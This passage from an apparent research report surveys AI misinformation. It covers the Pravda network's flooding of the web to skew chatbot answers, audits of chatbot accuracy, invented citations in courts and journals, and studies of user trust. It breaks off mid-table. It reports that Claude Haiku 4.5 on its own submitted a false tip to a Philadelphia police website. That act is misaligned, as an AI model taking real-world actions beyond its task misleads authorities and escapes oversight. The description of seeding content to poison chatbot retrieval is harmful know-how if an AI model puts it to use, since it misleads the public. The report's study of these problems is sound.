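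The best-known large-scale attempt to do this is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aiming more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade human readers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* counts only 207 false claims in that material. If every article carried one of them, each claim would have appeared on more than 17,000 pages on average. An assistant that finds five of these pages may appear to have five independent sources, although they all come from the same network.

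Blocking such a network is difficult because the same claims can appear on another site. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda pages directly in March 2025 and then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site.

False pages can have the same effect even when no government planted them. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *The Washington Post* tested chatbot-written voter guides. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) reports that the guides contained fictional races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts. Some of the chatbots had repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. AI-written errors or falsehoods had thus passed from the web into chatbots' answers through retrieval, without a new model having to be trained on them.

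The quality of the retrieved material greatly affects accuracy. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test in which models rated 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Without search, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though PolitiFact uses several grades between true and false, so some of the wrong ratings may have been close. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, though unevenly, and a curated set of evidence helped most.

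### NewsGuard's monitors

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims and has published some widely quoted failure rates.

| Test | False claims repeated | Questions not answered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Russian disinformation only | 32% | Not comparable |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not stated |

The June 2024 test used 57 prompts on each of ten chatbots. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that 152 of the 570 answers repeated the falsehood outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, and 389 did not repeat it. The 32% includes the answers with a disclaimer. Many of the chatbots cited fake local news sites as reliable sources, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). NewsGuard asked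 all ten companies for comment and received no replies.

NewsGuard (2025) stressed that the share of chatbot replies repeating a false claim almost doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, from 18% to 35%. But over the same period the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining replies, which did neither, rose from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots also gave acceptable answers more often.

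Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. By this rough calculation, the end of refusals accounts for about half of the overall increase. The rest may come from web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that search led some models to unreliable outlets and to Russian sites with names like those of established newspapers. The claims tested could also have contributed, since NewsGuard uses new ones each time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a somewhat lower rate for 11 chatbots, which could also be due to the change of claims.

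The scores for single products are even less certain, because each depends on only 30 answers. NewsGuard writes three prompts for each of ten claims. One is an innocent question, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates a malign user who wants help spreading it. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.67% in 2025, or 11 out of 30. Chance alone would typically move such a score by about nine points.

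Critics have objected that the leading and malign prompts provoke errors. NewsGuard replies that this is deliberate, because some people do approach chatbots with an agenda. That justifies including such prompts, but the average then reflects a mix of users that NewsGuard chose. It also combines two harms, misleading people and supplying propaganda to people who ask for it. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) states in its headline that one in three AI answers are false. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that chatbots repeated about one in three of the false claims that NewsGuard put to them in these ways.

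### Chatbots against search engines

Most audits don't compare chatbots' answers with what people would have found without them. NewsGuard and the US public radio network NPR did so in July 2026. They took 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. For example, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" referred to a historic site that Russia had shelled.

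They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically.

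The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports outright failure in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). All six chatbots rejected the false premise about the monastery.

Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo produced 62 AI summaries. Most debunked the narrative, but they failed to do so more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the narrative, and DuckDuckGo's results were in between. The average for all the summaries therefore describes none of the three products well. Google's matter most for the public because AI Overviews have 2.5 billion users a month, according to Google figures cited by Full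 Fact.

The comparison probably does show that a chatbot is a safer place to start than a search engine for questions of this kind, but the margin is uncertain. The search total includes Yandex, a Russian company. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed 6 times in 90, exactly the chatbots' rate. The 30 questions also cover only 15 stories, so a few difficult stories could affect many of the results.

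The standard for failure was also lenient for both pages of links and chatbot answers. A page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass, though a hurried reader might open a false one. A muddled chatbot answer would also pass. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI's note that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer and again at the end.

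Counting muddled answers as failures raises the chatbots' rate from 7% to about 25%, close to the 28% in NewsGuard's January monitor. The gap between 7% and 28% is therefore largely due to how failure is defined, though the monitor also used malign prompts, which NPR left out.

Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. It also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative, and DuckDuckGo's criticism was similar. Microsoft said that it bases its AI answers on search results and encourages users to check the sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to give accurate, balanced information and to note when sources conflict, and Meta pointed to protections in its training. Google's point about context is partly fair for readers who follow the links, but answers like Meta AI's about *Le Point* show that a caveat can come too late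 to help. The questions are probably rare, and the results do not measure how often users of any of these products encounter propaganda.

NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, or they may simply be what a search finds when reliable coverage is scarce.

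Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have already attracted attention, so other coverage of those claims may explain some of the difference. NewsGuard had written a fact check for every narrative in NPR's test. If these or similar articles were online, the chatbots had an easier task than they would have had with a falsehood that nobody had examined.

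The questions were also all in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Someone who asks in a language whose press is mostly state-controlled may therefore get a worse answer than these results suggest.

### Election questions and the count of errors

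The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, an academic audit of chatbots' answers about the 2024 UK general election, judged 78% of ChatGPT-4o's answers correct. Gemini often declined to answer. The researchers warned that assessing accuracy differently could change the result, as an audit from 2026 illustrates.

Forum AI, which builds automated judges to match experts' evaluations, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news subjects. Its *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026) reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers to questions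 about elections had a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The judges therefore found no factual error in most of the answers that failed.

Even the narrow measure depends on how much a chatbot writes. Suppose that every factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims has a 40% chance:

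$$1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 10\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 40\%$$

Two chatbots with the same error rate per claim could therefore differ as much as ChatGPT and Claude did. The longer answer gives the reader more false statements, but also more true ones. Counting errors per claim as well would show how much of the gap comes from length. Forum AI reports that its automated judges match experts far better than ordinary language models do, but they still add a source of error that the EBU and Full Fact avoided by using people.

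### Missing baselines and changing products

Apart from NPR's, these audits have almost no baseline. The EBU's journalists did not grade human-written answers to the same 30 questions, so it is hard to know how bad 45% is. Journalists also leave out context and cite weak sources, and strict colleagues might find at least a minor issue in a good share of their work. An auditor could mix reporters' answers with assistants' answers and not tell the graders which are which. The comparison would matter less for errors such as naming a dead Pope as the current one, which a newsroom would rarely publish.

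The EBU tested free versions because most people probably use them, so its results are a fair guide to common experience in mid-2025 but not to the best the companies could offer. Paid versions did not solve the problem in the Tow Center's test, but stronger models and longer reasoning reduced errors in several of the controlled experiments described earlier, and those improvements may reach free users later.

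Products also change faster than auditors can publish. NPR collected its answers in mid-July and reported them at the end of August. By then, Bing no longer produced an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR had sent to Microsoft, and Google had updated some of its responses. Repairs like these help later users, but they make the old questions useless for measuring progress. An auditor who replaces them needs new ones of equal difficulty, or a change in the score may reflect only the change of questions.

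## Recorded cases: where invented material entered courts, research and reference sources

Court files, reference lists and published reports show some of what people did with an assistant's answers, whereas audits record only the answers. Lawyers, researchers and consultants have included statements that a model invented in work under their own names. These records prove that such errors can reach documents that others rely on. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since most cases came to light only because someone caught the error.

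### From a chatbot's answer to a court's sanction

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because they had limited access to a database of federal decisions. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and included invented quotations.

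When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to the summary in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he punished them for persisting after the challenge as well as for the original mistake.

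The invented decisions entered the court's file but not its ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, however, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and an appeal court set it aside in June 2025.

Corrections can also fail. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which the corrected brief contained more invented cases. In Delaware, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations, then filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. That kind of error is harder to catch because a search for the case's name will find a real case.

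Lawyers can pick up invented cases without opening a chatbot. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to the *Guardian* report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), it came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Specialist legal research tools can hallucinate too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools, using retrieval, did so 17% to 33% of the time.

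### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025. A case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, so a few entries may stem from human error.

The database held 129 cases in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the number of cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools.

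Some of the fall in cases is probably due to delays in adding them to the database. If 117 of the 2,334 cases date from the fourth quarter, 2,217 are older. The database listed only 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 of the older cases after that date. The counts for the latest quarters will therefore keep rising for a while. On the other hand, judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented citations, which pushes the count up and makes the early growth look steeper than it was. If the count is still down once the late cases are added, that would be fairly good evidence of a real improvement.

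Other counts use different criteria. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) covers the whole UK and includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Not all of these involved hallucination. In one, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot was following a police officer's instructions to turn a mother's interviews into the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible.

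None of these figures measures how common invented citations are among all court filings. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, tried to measure this by checking citations in millions of US filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective every year, with no spike after chatbots arrived. People also get names, volumes and page numbers wrong, so citations were defective before ChatGPT too.

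This shows only that citations invented by AI are too few to stand out, not that they are absent. Suppose a year's filings contain ten million citations, of which 600,000 are defective. If AI invented another 15,000 of them, the rate would rise from 6% to 6.15%. Sobel, Liu and Park add that a human error and a hallucination can look the same on the page, and argue that courts should treat them alike.

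Charlotin does not consider the number of cases large. He told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. An invented precedent can therefore waste a court's time, or damage the reputation of a judge falsely named as its author, without changing the outcome. The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented citations, so it cannot be used to count those that went undetected.

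### Non-existent references in research

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an incorrect reference to work by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who works on spotting fabricated papers. Cabanac learned in early 2026 that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed it as published in *Nature*, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to a publication, did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that the reference came from a language model's suggestion and was included by mistake during drafting. Cabanac reported the error publicly in January, and the journal corrected it in March.

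The co-author said that the mistake did not affect the paper's conclusions, and this may often be true of invented references. An invented reference makes a statement look better supported than it is, but the statement can still be correct, so a count of invented references does not measure the number of false findings.

The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They found 95.1% of the titles in two large databases. They then used a language model to set aside items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and to re-read titles that the software had garbled. This left 1.54% without a match, and a Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

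A missing title doesn't prove that the work never existed, since the databases omit some journals and software misreads some references. A small share of references already had no match before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as background error and count only the excess. In simplified form, the number of invented references in a month is

$$N_t = R_t \times (u_t - u_0)$$

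where *R* is the number of references that month, *u*ₜ is the share without a match, and *u*₀ is the share in November 2022. If the share rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, a month with a million references would contain about 3,000 invented ones. (The actual calculation also allows for changes in which journals people cite.)

This gives 146,932 invented references for 2025, with the months after August projected from the trend. In August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. The excess was higher in papers whose abstracts looked AI-written, which supports the view that AI is the main cause, although the method cannot identify which individual references a model invented.

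Journalists at *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, examined just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in just over 4,000 held for all of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

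Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. The share citing a non-existent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified nearly 300 papers with such citations at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

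| Study | Papers from 2025 | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, open access | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences | About 2.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives | 2 to 23 percentage points above the earlier level |

Differences in subject explain some of these gaps, but not all. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in the same archive over more than three years, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). Practical Neurology reports that Topaz and colleagues excluded every reference without a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack, and did not estimate how many invented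 references they missed. Their total is probably far too low. The upward trend is more reliable because they used the same method for every year.

### How a checker can invent the problem

Automated checks can also produce many false alarms. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. The corrected version published in November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012.

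The first audit read references from PDF files using software that often lost spaces and attached stray text to the end of valid identifiers, which made real references look invented. The audit classed 939 citations as phantoms, but none of those that İlter could trace back to the papers' reference lists was fabricated. The audit also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, including three of the four that contained fabricated references.

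Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real works, such as a genuine subject with invented authors. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. A program that checked only whether the identifier worked would have approved them, so people still have to read the entries. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, researchers applied a deliberately strict standard and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinations.

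Journal screening clearly stops some invented references, but the number is disputed. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. That sample leaves out papers that journals rejected. Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that its software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion before publication.

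### A commissioned report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report assessed a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. As the Associated Press reported that October, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He went on to find about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

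In October the department published a corrected version that removed the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte repaid part of its fee. The refund was A$98,000, less than a quarter of the total, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

By then the errors had been in an official document for about three months. Deloitte and the department had both reviewed it and missed them. Rudge caught the first one because he knew the supposed author's work, and Cabanac found the dental reference for much the same reason. Readers without such knowledge would have had to look up every source, which few people do with a long government report.

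*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* also mentions the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, whose fabricated citations were found only after publication. In June 2026, Hale (*A major KPMG report on AI*) reported hallucinations in a publication about AI by KPMG, another large consultancy.

### Inventions that spread from paper to paper

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, who researches data and education, received a journal submission that cited a paper under his name that he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026), he describes searching for the title and finding it again with a co-author, a different year and a different journal. He then found a growing number of papers on Google Scholar that treated it as a real source.

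A later study, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, featured in Digital Humanities Now, examined 137 papers found through searches for this reference. Most versions of the reference recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and nearly 30% were duplicates. Researchers may have copied the reference from one another, but a model can also give the same invented reference to many users. Both probably contributed, and the published papers alone are not enough to determine how each duplicate arose.

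Invented references can spread by copying, even without AI. Elsevier once made up a reference to show authors how to format their lists, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) counted more than 500 citations to it. AI has made invented references much easier to produce. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in titles that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. Their main count can miss the most widely copied inventions because, according to the study's supplement, it treats any title that appears in at least three records as real.

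### When models repeat a published error

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" describes no real technique. Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced its origin in an April 2025 article in *The Conversation*. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in English in papers by Iranian scientists, probably in place of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

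By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the nonsense phrase. Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned it by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 regularly supplied the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still supplied it. The models probably learned it from Common Crawl, though the companies' training data are not public.

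Scanning software and a probable translation error created the phrase, and the models copied it from their training text, so it illustrates re-entry better than hallucination. It is not a case of model collapse, but it shows that a single published error can persist in models for years, and that correcting a journal article does not remove the error from a model that has already learned it.

There is less evidence that models repeat errors *invented by models*. In the study of Williamson's phantom paper, AI wrote ten essays on a related subject. About 9% of their references were invented, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. The model may have picked it up from published papers or the web, or reassembled it from the same plausible parts.

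A model that retrieves web pages can repeat errors from AI-written pages without any new training. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the chatbot Grok, nine times in response to just over a dozen questions. In one answer, ChatGPT repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the *Guardian* had already debunked, though citing an AI-written page does not in itself make an answer false. Retrieval also led the voter guides described earlier to repeat misinformation from AI-generated websites.

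### A false tip with no person in between

In all the cases above, a person passed on or published the invented material. In July 2026, however, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, itself submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

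A tip that presents invented information as fact fits the definition of a hallucination, but that term describes only the text. The more serious failure was the decision to send the tip to a real police force, and a model could make that mistake even if inventing the details was part of its task.

As far as anyone has reported, the tip never became public misinformation. But it reached the police without first going through a lawyer, author or editor who might have doubted it, and no outsider had a chance to stop the error before then.

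## Studies of people: belief, checking and trust in AI answers

The recorded cases cover people who passed on invented material, but not those who doubted an answer and discarded it. Surveys and experiments can cover both groups. Surveys measure how many people ask assistants about public affairs and how much they say they trust them. In experiments, researchers show different answers to randomly assigned groups and compare what the groups believe afterwards. This can establish cause and effect, though usually among paid volunteers or students over a few minutes.

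### Who sees AI answers, and who clicks through

The share of people who get news from chatbots is small but growing. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people worldwide use them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use ranges from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The growth is mostly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no increase in the UK or US. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes in August 2025, and 75% never did.

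These figures understate exposure, because people also ask assistants about things they would not call news. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 24% of people used AI weekly to look for information, but only 6% used it for news. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked one for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election.

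Other people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries. Google returned an AI answer for 49% of the queries phrased as questions and 51% of those about health.

People probably check sources less often than they say in surveys. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds most responsible. The institute also gives a figure of 4%, which is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not use chatbots for news.

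Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people checked the citations in AI answers. They invited 303 people to ask a website running on GPT-4 ten questions of their own, and gave some of them answers with citations. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%). But 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, so many of them could truthfully have said that they check sources, even though they accepted most answers without checking. Participants had little at stake, however, and might check more carefully before voting or making a medical decision.

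### Stated trust and the names of news outlets

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. This gap does not show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, since people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

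People's trust in an AI answer is closely related to their trust in the outlets it cites. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. More than 90% trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the cited source, about 25% if they were neutral about the source, and about 10% if they completely distrusted it.

The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, commissioned the survey, and Reeves uses the results to argue that AI companies need publishers' work. The pattern is plausible, but the survey compares people's own ratings of sources and answers, so it cannot show how much trust a famous name adds to a given answer. In a second article on the same survey, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that about a third of people who completely trust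 a source feel no need to click through to it. Readers may therefore trust an answer more because it cites an outlet, without checking what the outlet wrote. This matters because about a third of answers in the EBU's audit had serious sourcing problems.

Li and Aral tested the effect of an AI label with 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults. Everyone read the same text from Google's AI Overviews, but some saw it presented as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it with a friend when they believed AI had written it. One of the researchers' statistical checks did not confirm the effect on trust, so the evidence is stronger for the effect on willingness to share.

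### Telling right answers from wrong ones

On difficult questions, people are only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

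On the scale used earlier for hallucination detectors, where guessing scores 0.5, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models contained useful information about their errors that their answers did not convey.

On the exam questions, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Deferring to the model was therefore reasonable for people who knew little about the subject, even though the model was often wrong.

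Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. Explanations of around 100 words raised confidence more than short ones, which raised it more than a bare statement of the answer. On the same scale as before, people's judgment scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which is no real difference. The models are old, and the researchers chose questions so that the models got only about half to two-thirds of them right. People would presumably overestimate a better model by less.

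People do better on general subjects. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults 18 answers each to questions about topics such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true, and others were false versions that the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write. People rated the true answers about 0.8 points higher than the false ones on a five-point accuracy scale. The gap was about 0.7 points for people with a strong preference for definite answers and about 0.9 for people with a weak one.

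Even so, people may accept a false answer when they have nothing better. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI-generated character invented answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions users asked, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

The way users say they spot hallucinations suggests why many go unnoticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. That method works for clumsy errors but not for a wrong date in a well-written answer.

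### Whether citations make people more careful

Citations give people a way to catch errors, but they also make answers more believable to people who do not check them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, and five raised trust no more than one did. Random citations, taken from other participants' questions, also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

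Li and Aral found that links raised both trust and willingness to share, and that invalid or hallucinated links raised them as much as valid ones did. Their study and Ding and colleagues' differ on whether the quality of a citation matters. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues' participants could see a web address by hovering over a citation, and a random address may have looked obviously irrelevant.

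In Ding and colleagues' study, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed weak sources, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues prefer the second explanation, but their design cannot rule out the first. Similarly, people in Li and Aral's experiment who trusted AI answers more spent less time on them.

### Whether admitting uncertainty helps

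People are less confident in an answer when its wording expresses doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues had models begin with "I am not sure" instead of "I am sure", people rated the answers as less likely to be correct. Nahar and colleagues cite another experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it.

Expressing doubt is useful only if it appears when the answer is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues assigned the three levels of wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") without regard to how likely the model was to be right. They then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. In those cases, participants' confidence was closer to the true accuracy, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. Participants did not answer more questions correctly, because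 knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply the right one. The doubt may still help limit misinformation if it stops someone from repeating the answer.

Showing doubt in the wrong places can reduce trust in accurate information. Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer orange where the model's certainty was low and green where it was high. People trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them, even when the text contained both colours.

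Refusing to answer prevents a false answer, but people dislike refusals. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, even though they recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate. Hallucinations scored about a point and a half higher than refusals on a five-point satisfaction scale. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a short explanation, such as "I found conflicting information", raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9, but when four were refusals, it made no clear difference.

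This fits the earlier suggestion that companies favour models that guess because customers dislike refusals, but it does not show that companies act on that dislike. The participants were also rating replies to someone else's questions, and a wrong reply had no consequences for them.

Refusals did not make people trust the remaining answers more. This was sensible, since half of those answers were false however often the assistant refused. The result could be different in an experiment where the more cautious assistant was also more accurate.

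### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people keep trusting an assistant that repeatedly gets things wrong unless someone tells them about the errors.

The participants, all psychology students, first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a given answer and allowed to use false information. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against every student's original answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

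| Experiment | Last question | Told the correct answers? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
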